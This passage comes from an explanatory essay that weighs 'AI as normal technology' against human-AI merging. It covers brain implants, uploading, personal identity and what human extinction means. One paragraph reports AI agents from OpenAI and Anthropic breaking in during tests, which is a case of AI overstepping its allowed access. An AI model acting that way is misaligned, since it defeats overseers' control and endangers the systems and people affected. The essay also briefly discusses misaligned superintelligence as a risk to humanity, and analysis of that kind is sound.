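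Abundance and protection therefore both depend on alignment. A misaligned superintelligence might understand cancer perfectly and not act to cure it. But alignment wouldn't prevent misuse. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones considers two worst cases: a superintelligence that wipes people out, perhaps without malice, and an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands.

Narrower AI might offer some of the benefits with less danger. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and it doesn't run a laboratory or pursue plans of its own. Amodei treats it as encouraging evidence, but his forecast depends on AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does. People who relied on narrow systems would probably make slower progress, but they would also have more time. Bostrom accepts that better treatments for ageing would let people alive today wait longer for a safer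 superintelligence.

### Continuity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect superintelligence to force this choice on people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They use "normal" to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to advise how to treat AI. They reject the idea of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species.

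*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process by which people adopt those products and organisations adapt to them. In slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, because a model that does well in tests may still be too unreliable to use. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and it took decades to rebuild factories around many small ones. If AI spreads in the same way, hospitals, courts and employers will have time to find mistakes and write rules, and people will keep control by adapting their institutions as they go, without having to solve alignment once and for all.

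Amodei also expects laws, habits and slow experiments to hold AI back, but he thinks an intelligent enough system would gradually find ways around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits will last much longer. If they are right, people will probably be safer, but many will die of diseases that Amodei hopes AI will cure.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could spread slowly at first and still become unlike any earlier technology. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with electricity, because AI might eventually do the work of the engineers who build it, which electricity never could. The history of electricity is good evidence about how slowly organisations change, but much weaker evidence about what AI will eventually be able to do.

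Kapoor was still presenting the thesis in January 2026, when Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a discussion with him about AI as a powerful but normal general-purpose technology. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which the companies disclosed that summer, are harder to reconcile with the thesis. They happened during tests, so slow adoption by hospitals or courts would not have prevented them. But the companies investigated and tightened their safeguards, much as other industries do after accidents. AI's recent results in mathematics challenge the thesis less, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect new abilities to arrive faster than people can put them to use.

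Slow adoption also wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden change.

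## Can people merge with AI?

Most advocates of merging accept that machines will overtake the unaided human mind. They think, for different reasons, that people could keep up by joining with the machines.

### The case for merging

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil points out that neurons work at hundreds of cycles a second and computer chips at billions. He expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels during the 2030s and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of our reasoning, to remote computers. The neocortex grew as humans evolved, which helped make language and science possible, and Kurzweil thinks artificial layers would add abilities that nobody can yet imagine. On this view, AI extends the human mind rather than competing with it. Fortune (2026) gives his dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger.

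Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more worried about speed. *Human–AI symbiosis*, an entry on the fan site Muskwiki, quotes a 2024 interview in which he estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Computers can exchange trillions of bits per second, so he thinks people need a much faster connection to stay involved in what AI does. His estimate is about right. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at roughly 5 bits a word, communicates 80,000 bits over the day's 86,400 seconds. But that average includes sleep and silence, when a faster connection would make no difference.

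In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight. Otherwise, he wrote, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Altman hoped for a single team whose members all cared about one another, but connecting people to AI wouldn't produce that by itself, since people all have human brains and still go to war.

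On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his earlier statements. The two positions are compatible, since a person could merge with AI through such tools. But people normally stay in charge of their tools, whereas in 2017 Altman expected people to design their own descendants.

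### Relying on AI assistants

In his post, Altman counts becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one form of merging, and says the process began when phones and search engines started to direct people's attention. Screens and microphones already provide the connection this form needs. To assess this kind of merging, researchers would need to measure how well a person and an AI do together, how well the AI does alone, and what the person can still do without it. The fractions experiment described earlier measured the last of these, and the people who had practised with an assistant did worse.

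The Nation's essay offers weaker evidence. Its author asked a class of 350 university students whether they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. Many of them could have been thinking of the same few classmates.

Relying on an AI assistant isn't merging as defined here, because the person can put the phone away. But it may affect more people than any implant will for a long time. Someone who accepts an AI's suggestions all day has handed over much of their thinking, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to the merging Kurzweil describes.

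### Brain implants

An implant has to detect the activity of neurons, turn it into commands, and keep working for years in living tissue. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine story about Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, describes the company's method. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Software then works out which movement the patient intends and moves a cursor.

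Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by late November. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has now allowed the company to start LINK, a trial for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them. LINK is a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval to sell a product. It is expected to include hundreds of participants, according to Dir.bg's *Neuralink получи разрешение за изпитания на мозъчните си импланти върху стотици пациенти*, although Silverman notes that the company's announcement gave no number. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that Musk had predicted about 1,000 patients by 2026.

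The implants are very useful to the people who have them. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, reports that participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One has fed himself with a robotic arm, and a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Neuralink said in January that it had recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. But some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the published evidence on several kinds of implant and found that the studies were small and their long-term follow-up was incomplete. This evidence is too limited to justify operating on healthy people.

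Other implants decode attempted speech. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, has used one to communicate more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harrell did so at home without researchers present.

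These devices restore abilities rather than add new ones. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant reads his intended movements, and any AI he consults answers on a screen. In October Neuralink demonstrated a prototype that lets a user start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and a task, as described in NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026). This silent voice command could change the life of someone who cannot speak, but most people can already give the same command aloud.

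A merger would also need signals to travel into the brain. *The Extended Mind* (bedwards, 2025) calls today's brain-computer interfaces read-only. This is a little too strong, since some experimental devices stimulate the brain, cochlear implants deliver sound, and electrodes can ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. But nobody knows how to send a thought, such as the reason an argument fails, into a brain. Engineers would have to connect the device to areas involved in memory and reasoning, where the neural code is much harder to read than in the motor cortex. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 84 million neurons per electrode.

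Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, plans to connect with neurons through molecules and to send and receive information using ultrasound, and hopes to avoid putting implants in brain tissue. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company launched in January with $252 million, including money from OpenAI, and thinks of its work "in decades rather than years". Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his own head but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

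### How fast is the link, and does speed help?

On 2 October 2026 Neuralink claimed a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second, in a post quoted by the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026). The company puts an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8–10, but nobody has independently checked the comparison. Such tests usually measure how quickly and accurately a person picks targets. On a grid of 900 squares, one correct choice conveys log<sub>2</sub>(900) ≈ 9.8 bits, so the record would correspond to about seven correct choices every six seconds. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) warns that rates from different laboratories are hard to compare. One reason is that the result depends on the number of targets and on how testers count mistakes.

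Words are easier to compare than bits, so the table converts at 5 bits a word, because English text carries about one bit per letter once a reader takes the context into account. The last row assumes an AI model that writes 100 tokens, or word fragments, per second.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with a Neuralink implant, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant, average | 56 | 4.7 |
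| A faster speech implant, average | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |
| AI model | 4,500 | 375 |

Researchers who compared 17 languages got a higher figure for speech, about 39 bits per second. Their figure is higher because they judged how predictable each syllable was from only the one before it. Even at that rate, speech is much slower than the model. Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute is slightly slower than ordinary speech.

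Some devices may carry far more. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but this was a benchmark of the device, and Paradromics' *Clinical Study* warns that the result can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses. Rates in people have grown more slowly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives 3.7 bits per second as the best result of a 2017 Stanford study. The rate then rose to 11.32 in nine years, doubling about every five and a half years. Musk expects later implants to beat the record by orders of magnitude, but at the past pace a hundredfold increase would take until the 2060s.

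A faster link may not help much, because the brain would still work at the same speed. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second in tasks ranging from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion bits per second. They concluded that Musk could communicate with a computer about as well by telephone as through a bundle of electrodes.

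Suppose an engineer spends 50 minutes deciding what she wants an AI to build and 10 minutes dictating her instructions. An instantaneous link between her brain and the AI would cut the hour to 50 minutes. The AI then writes a 90,000-word report in 20 minutes. At 240 words a minute, she needs more than six hours to read it. Sending the words straight into her brain would save time only if she could also understand them faster. The AI could send her just its conclusion, but that would be advice, which she could get without a brain link.

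The 10-bit estimate probably understates what a good link could do, because it counts only what people manage to express. An architect might picture a staircase in a moment but need half an hour to describe it. An implant that could read the picture would save her nearly all of that time, but it wouldn't help her design staircases any faster.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

To get past that limit, engineers would have to speed up thinking itself. One proposal is to gradually replace parts of the brain with artificial equivalents. For each part, researchers would need to measure the signals it receives and sends in every kind of situation, build a substitute that responds the same way, and connect it to all the neighbouring cells without interrupting the person's life. The substitute would also have to learn, because living neurons change their connections as people form memories.

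Nobody has done this for any part of a human brain that thinks. In one of the closest experiments, from 2018, American researchers recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed to form memories, while epilepsy patients did a memory test. They then stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's successful attempts, and scores rose by about a third. The device helped the hippocampus but did not replace it.

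The scale is also discouraging, because replacing a brain's 86 billion neurons over 20 years would mean replacing about 136 every second, each with thousands of connections. Kurzweil expects microscopic robots to make this possible, but nobody has built robots that can do it. Even then, a brain rebuilt with exact substitutes would think no faster than the original. Engineers would have to change the substitutes to gain speed, and speeding up one small region might achieve little because it would have to wait for slower ones.

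### Uploading

Uploading would replace the whole brain at once. Researchers would have to preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to trace every connection, work out how strong each one is and how it changes, and then run a simulation. Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that wants to preserve brains for uploading, according to The Nation. Nobody is close to making an upload, and whether one would be the same person is a separate question.

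A fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, appears to be the largest that researchers have mapped in full. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. The Allen Institute has helped to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which bedwards says contains 84,000 neurons and 500 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. A scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a scan of it would need about 1.7 million petabytes.

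A wiring diagram isn't an emulation, either. Researchers turned the fly's diagram into a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting food and starting to eat, but the simulation left out most of the brain's chemistry and could not learn. Other teams have simulated many more neurons without copying the wiring of any individual brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does, largely because the diagram does not show how strong the connections are or how chemical signals change them.

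The largest complete neural map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 140,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would map a human brain early in the next century. Two data points are far too few for a forecast, and AI could make mapping much faster. But if a very capable AI has to develop uploading, people will have to live with that AI before anyone can upload.

### Would merging protect people?

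Every ambitious form of merging has the same timing problem, because it comes too late to make the first superintelligence safe. By Kurzweil's own dates, AI matches people 16 years before they merge with it. During those years, ordinary humans would have to keep increasingly capable machines safe, and if they could do that, merging would no longer be their main protection. Altman's investments show a similar gap, with OpenAI building more capable AI now while Merge Labs has plans that span decades. Merging could still help people adapt once AI was safe.

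Even a merger that arrived in time could go wrong. If an implant could put ideas into someone's mind, a misaligned AI, or a company with its own interests, might use it to change what the person wanted. Altman complained in 2017 that he found it hard to resist online algorithms that reached him only through a screen, and an implant could influence people more directly.

A person merged with AI would also have difficulty competing with an AI working alone, because the human half would slow the work. Suppose an AI working alone finishes a task in 2 minutes. A merged worker's artificial half takes 1 minute and the human half takes another 9 to consider the result, so the worker needs 10 minutes, five times as long. If the AI in both cases becomes ten times as fast, the one working alone finishes in 12 seconds, while the merged worker needs 9 minutes and 6 seconds, more than 45 times as long.

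An employer would accept the delay if human judgement improved the result enough. In 2005, teams of people with chess programs could beat strong programs playing alone. Today's programs play so well that a human partner rarely improves their moves and can easily make them worse. If other work changes in the same way, firms and armies will have a reason to let the human part of a merged person decide less and less, until it has no real influence. The merged person could remain alive and comfortable, but merging would only have delayed the loss of power it was supposed to prevent.

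The chess comparison has a limit, because in chess everybody agrees what counts as winning. Human judgement matters more when people have to decide what they want, and they can do that slowly, as a homeowner chooses what to build and lets faster workers lay the bricks. But this works only if the AI is aligned, meaning that it faithfully pursues the goal people chose. People could instruct a trustworthy AI by talking to it, and would hardly need an implant.

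Laws could also protect the human half, for example by requiring a person to approve certain decisions. That would reduce the pressure within a country, but not between rival countries. The requirement also protects people only if whoever approves a decision has time to understand it.

### Delaying AI or enhancing people first

Some advocates of merging want governments to slow AI down so that merging has more time to catch up. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts this plan, because limits on AI would need unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It favours merging people and machines faster instead. The worry about coercion is reasonable if governments try to control what everyone does with a computer. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories make, so governments could restrict the largest projects with much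 less intrusion.

The delay would probably have to be longer than most people have in mind. The plan in *AI 2040* would postpone superintelligence by ten years. If implants kept improving at the pace of the past nine years, the cursor record would reach about 39 bits per second in that time, roughly a tenth of the model's rate in the table. That would greatly help paralysed people but do almost nothing to make anyone the equal of a superintelligence.

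Enhanced people might help in another way, by solving alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop its development, favour making people more intelligent for this reason. Such people would only need to understand how to make a superintelligence safe, which is much more achievable than outthinking one. But children born from embryos selected for intelligence today would not be adult researchers until the late 2040s, and nobody has shown that a brain implant can make a healthy adult better at research. The approach therefore needs a long halt in AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept.

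Uploading is a better answer to the problem of speed. If a computer ran an upload 100 times as fast as a living brain, the nine minutes of consideration in the earlier example would take about five seconds. But an AI designed for the task could still be faster or cheaper than a copy of a brain that evolved for other purposes. Competition might also push people to edit their uploads, removing boredom, family loyalties or anything else that interfered with work.

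### Who would get access?

According to The Nation's essay, the rich will reserve uploading for themselves, because they already separate themselves from everyone else with gated communities and bunkers. That is a guess about their motives, and companies often make more money by selling to everyone. Cost could exclude most people even if nobody intended it. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that a Neuralink implant will cost about $40,000 including surgery. At that price, implants for all of the world's roughly 8 billion people would cost more than twice the world's annual economic output.

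Prices would fall if robots did most of the surgery and factories made millions of devices, but who got them first would still matter. If enhancement improved a person's ability to earn money or plan a campaign, the first users could stay ahead, and everyone else might lose influence to other people before losing any to AI. If it brought no such advantage, unequal access would do less harm, but merging would also offer little protection against AI.

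Many people might not want an implant at any price. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that someone at work would integrate with AI first, and that others would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. Politico reported his remarks, which caltrek reposted in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*. Kurzweil, quoted in The Nation, is blunter about people who don't upgrade: "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If they are right, people could formally refuse but might lose their jobs for it. Having a device removed from the brain is also much harder than replacing a phone.

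People who merge with AI would depend on whoever maintains the device. More than 350 blind people received artificial retinas from the American company Second Sight, which ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them around 2020. When an implant failed, its owner lost a limited form of sight and could no longer count on anyone to repair the device. Someone who had moved part of their memory or reasoning onto a company's computers could lose much more.

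## Would merging count as human survival?

If engineers solved these problems and a person's whole mind came to run on artificial hardware, whether that person had survived would be a separate question from whether humanity had. A faulty upload could kill one person while the rest of humanity thrived, or everyone could survive as software with no biological humans left.

### One man, two procedures

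In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines two things that could happen to a man called Dave.

In the gradual version, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that responds to every signal exactly as the old tissue did. They replace another 1 per cent each month, and after 100 months none of his biological brain is left. He goes to work and sees his friends throughout, and neither he nor anyone else notices any difference.

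In the scanning version, a machine records Dave's whole brain at once without damaging it, and a computer runs the result. Two beings now remember being Dave. BioDave gets up from the scanner and goes home, and DigiDave wakes up on the computer.

Many people would say that Dave survives the gradual replacement and that the scan only copies him. Philosophers disagree about whether that reaction is right, mainly because they have different views of what makes a later person the same as an earlier one.

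### What makes someone the same person?

The table applies four accounts to Dave. The last column adds a scan that destroys his brain, which may be easier to develop than a harmless one.

| Account | What survival requires | 1% a month | Harmless scan | Destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Memories, intentions and character that carry on from Dave's without branching | Dave survives | Strictly, neither is Dave | Dave survives as DigiDave |
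| Closest continuer | Being the later individual most closely related to Dave | Dave survives | BioDave is Dave | Dave survives as DigiDave |
| Biological (brain) | The same living brain | Dave dies | BioDave is Dave | Dave dies |
| Biological (organism) | The same living body | Dave may survive while his body lives | BioDave is Dave | Dave dies if his body does |

Copying is a problem for psychological accounts of identity. BioDave and DigiDave both carry on Dave's memories and character, but they can't both be Dave, because they are separate people. DigiDave could be switched off while BioDave lived on. Some defenders therefore say that continuity amounts to identity only while it doesn't branch. Taken strictly, that means Dave ceased to exist during a painless scan and BioDave is a new person. The closest-continuer account avoids this result but makes DigiDave's identity depend on whether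 BioDave survives. DigiDave is Dave if the technician destroys the original brain but a copy if the technician leaves it intact, even though DigiDave himself is the same in both cases.

Biological accounts easily identify Dave with BioDave after the harmless scan, since only BioDave has Dave's body. Gradual replacement is harder for them. If Dave is a living brain, he must die at some point during the 100 months, even though nothing he does or says changes. If he is a whole organism, he might survive the loss of his biological brain as long as the rest of his body lives, as Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. But then he would stay with his body, and nobody could move him to a computer.

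In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent favoured a psychological account of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The philosophers also considered a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Thirty-eight per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards death. In the 2020 edition of the survey, more than half of respondents considered uploading a form of death and just over a quarter considered it survival.

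### Does it matter whether the upload is Dave?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people attach too much importance to this question. As Weir explains in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), people tend to assume that any future person either is them or isn't, which would require something like an indivisible soul. Parfit thought a person was more like a nation. Historians can list everything that changed in England after the Norman conquest of 1066. Someone who then asks whether it was still the same nation has no further fact to discover and can only decide how to use the words. Similarly, someone who knew everything about Dave's brain and mind in month 50 would have nothing left to find out about whether he was still Dave.

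Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose that a destructive upload onto a single computer is as good for Dave as waking up tomorrow. If a second computer runs a copy at the same time, neither upload can be Dave, because two people can't both be him. But it would be absurd to call this outcome as bad as death, since the second computer takes nothing away from the first upload. So Dave has reason to care about psychological continuity rather than identity, and he can have that continuity with both uploads.

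Parfit's view that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival may encourage anyone who wants to upload. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he also suggested that this makes ordinary survival about as bad as being destroyed and copied. Weir reads Parfit as leaving people with only a modest reason to care about whoever carries on their memories and plans.

Weir thinks this creates a dilemma for transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond human limits. They want to become posthuman largely to avoid dying, which makes most sense if identity is a deep fact. But they think uploading can work because they regard a person as a pattern, and if Parfit is right, that belief removes much of the reason to care about living on. The dilemma is less troubling for someone who mainly wants their work to continue or their children to keep a parent, because DigiDave could fulfil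 both wishes.

### Can Dave survive one step at a time?

Chalmers begins his argument for gradual uploading by asking whether the result would be conscious. If Dave's consciousness ended during the 100 months, it would either vanish suddenly or fade. Sudden disappearance would mean that replacing one tiny component, perhaps a single neuron, ended a full mental life. Fading would mean that by month 50 Dave might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both much harder to accept than Dave staying conscious throughout.

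The argument assumes that circuits could copy everything relevant that neurons do, and nobody knows whether that is possible. It also does not completely rule out fading, because circuits that reproduced Dave's behaviour would make him describe the sunset the same way whether or not he saw red.

Chalmers then argues that the conscious result would be Dave. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't seem to turn a person into someone else, so after each month Dave is the same person as the month before. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so the wholly artificial person after 100 months is Dave. Anyone who disagrees seems to have to say that one of the steps killed him, even though surgeons could make each step as small as replacing one neuron.

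Arguments of this form can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. Similarly, each replacement might preserve nearly all of Dave while the small losses add up. If each one preserved 99 per cent of whatever matters, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 months (0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.366). Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so on this view ordinary life might be gradually killing us too. This reply is strong against anyone who thinks survival requires the same atoms, but weaker against someone who thinks it requires living tissue, because the natural process puts new matter into tissue that stays alive.

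Chalmers also imagines speeding up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours or seconds. In the extreme case, surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which looks a lot like destroying it and building a copy. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, whose argument Weber discusses, conclude that people survive either both gradual replacement and destructive scanning, or neither.

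Weber thinks the speed of replacement can affect whether someone survives. A car remains the same car if a garage replaces its parts over many years, but replacing them all overnight produces a different car. New parts need time to become established. To adapt Weber's simplified model to Dave, suppose each new circuit takes three months to become established. If surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain a month, only 3 per cent is new at any time, and the other 97 per cent keeps the whole going. At 10 per cent a month, 30 per cent is new. If they replace everything at once, no established part remains to keep Dave in existence.

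Weber accepts that this implies either an exact point at which people stop surviving or a range of borderline cases, as with ordinary objects. The comparison also assumes that people persist as cars do. Chalmers suspects that whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship is partly a question about words, but that whether a person survives is a deeper question. He is reasonably confident that Dave would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate to have a destructive scan himself.

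### Could merging be suicide?

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried. Futurism's *Scientist* reports her warning that merging with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind". Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, retells part of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment, so he pays a company to scan his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android, but finds himself still in the scanner, with the tumour. The android gets his possessions and legal identity, while Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon.

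Schneider concludes that the android isn't Jake just because it has his mental pattern. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as people ordinarily do. BioDave, unlike DigiDave, follows such a path from Dave. If a harmless scan doesn't move Dave to a computer, it is hard to see how destroying his brain afterwards would do so. Parfit could reply that Jake should mind less than he does, but that would comfort few people in Jake's position.

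In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of transhumanism, argues more broadly that nobody could upload a self, because a self, unlike an uploaded mind, can't be copied. But although two uploads can't both be the original person, it doesn't follow that a single upload can't be. The same reasoning would apply to biological people if a machine could duplicate them atom by atom, and inventing that machine wouldn't show that they had never been selves.

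The problem of duplication doesn't count against gradual replacement, because Dave follows a continuous path and leaves no original behind. In this case, Schneider worries instead that artificial parts might not support consciousness and that the person might change too much. TNW (2019) reports that she thinks a few chips would have no dire effect, but that she doesn't know whether to draw the line at 15 per cent replacement or 75. "Any choice seems arbitrary," she said. Dave would reach those figures in months 15 and 75. If no line is better than another, it is hard to be sure whether he survives.

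Her worry about change is especially serious for merging because Dave's circuits do exactly what his neurons did, while advocates of merging want circuits that do far more. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of the mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity between the stages. Children do grow into very different adults. But if a posthuman remembered Dave's life only as well as Dave remembers being two, Dave would have survived only in a very weak sense, and he could reasonably want more.

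Trying out the procedure wouldn't show whether people survive it, because a perfect copy of Dave would behave normally and sincerely claim to be Dave whether or not Dave had died. Chalmers predicts that once people see friends and relatives behaving normally after gradual uploading, the belief that it killed them will come to seem faintly ridiculous. But they could see the same behavior after a fatal procedure, so a whole population could adopt one without anyone reporting a problem. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer gradual replacement, which more of the accounts treat as survival, and to be very wary of destructive scans.

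### How can a species end without dying out?

The dodo died out and left no descendants. Some small feathered dinosaurs are gone too, but nothing had to kill the last of them, because their line gradually changed into birds. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. Every chick belonged to the same species as its parents, much as Dave seems each month to be the same person he was the month before.

Technology could change humans much faster. In a 2023 Salon article, Torres imagines people altering their genes until, after one or two generations, a new posthuman species has arisen. Torres calls the end of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction", and reserves "final extinction" for cases in which our species also leaves no successors. "Normative extinction" occurs when our successors lack something that matters, such as consciousness. Schneider treats merging as one way synthetic beings could supplant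 organic ones, and warns that the resulting beings might not be conscious.

Human extinction here means terminal extinction, as defined at the start, but other writers use the words differently. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours as human, even if they aren't biological. So two people can agree that humanity must not go extinct even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

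### Would a world of posthumans be a catastrophe?

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". Posthumans would be Earth-originating intelligent life, so the disappearance of every biological human wouldn't by itself count as that kind of extinction. The answer then depends on what counts as desirable. A world of conscious posthumans with good lives probably wouldn't be a catastrophe under this definition. It almost certainly would be a catastrophe if everyone uploaded and no upload was conscious, even if the uploads went on talking and trading.

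Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, humanity survives but never develops the technology for a much better future, even if people live ordinary, peaceful lives for a million years. Under his definition, a successful future could include the end of *Homo sapiens*.

| Future | Is *Homo sapiens* extinct? | Is humanity extinct, on Greaves and MacAskill's definition? | Is it an existential catastrophe, on Bostrom's definition? |
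|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes a conscious, flourishing posthuman | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Everyone uploads, but no upload is conscious | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Some people become flourishing posthumans and the rest live on unchanged | No | No | Probably not |
| People stay as they are and technology stagnates permanently | No | No | Yes |
| A war kills everyone and leaves no successors | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

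Bostrom designed his definition of existential risk to identify losses of long-term potential, not everything worth preventing, so none of this makes it wrong. If an AI killed all of the more than eight billion people alive and then built a splendid civilisation, that might not meet the definition, but it would still be worth preventing. The definition also means that people can't use estimates of existential risk to find out whether their descendants will be biological humans.

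### Is "successionism" a misleading word?

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the term "successionism" draws attention away from many other people whose plans would also end biological humanity. Successionists would let separate AI systems take over from humans. Many people in the technology industry reject that, but want humans to enhance or upload themselves until posthumans run the world. According to Torres, both groups want our species to be superseded but disagree about who should supersede it.

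Some people want posthumans to exist but also want unchanged humans to live on, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence wouldn't last, because unchanged humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources posthumans wanted.

The complaint about the word "successionist" is fair, because someone who reads that an AI executive isn't one could easily assume that he wants biological humans to stay in charge. But Torres's preferred term, "pro-extinctionist", is too sweeping. Torres's examples include Altman, because he hopes for merging, and Amodei, who wrote that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out. People can want merging or uploading without wanting biological humans to die out, and they may not share Torres's prediction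 that these technologies would lead to that.

That prediction is plausible but far from certain. People have wiped out many species that were in their way, but they have also set aside land for animals that bring them little profit. Posthumans who used to be human might, at first, have siblings or old friends among the unchanged. Like the AI in Stock's argument, they might give up very little by leaving people alone, but they would still need a reason to do it.

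### What about people who say no?

The most natural reply to Torres is that voluntary change differs from extinction in the ways that matter. A plague that ends a species causes suffering and cuts lives short. If everyone chose to become posthuman and was glad of it, nobody would be worse off. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns similarly argues that extinction wouldn't be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive at the time.

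Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and that it wouldn't be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. By the same reasoning, a truly voluntary change into posthumans should be acceptable. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children the greatest of conceivable crimes. But even he might have accepted the change, because posthumans could go on having descendants. People who value the human species for its own sake have the clearest objection.

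The reply works only if people know what they are choosing. If a biological account of identity is right, a destructive scan kills the person, even if the upload it produces is happy. Billions of people could then die by accident because they chose a scan in the hope of waking up on a computer.

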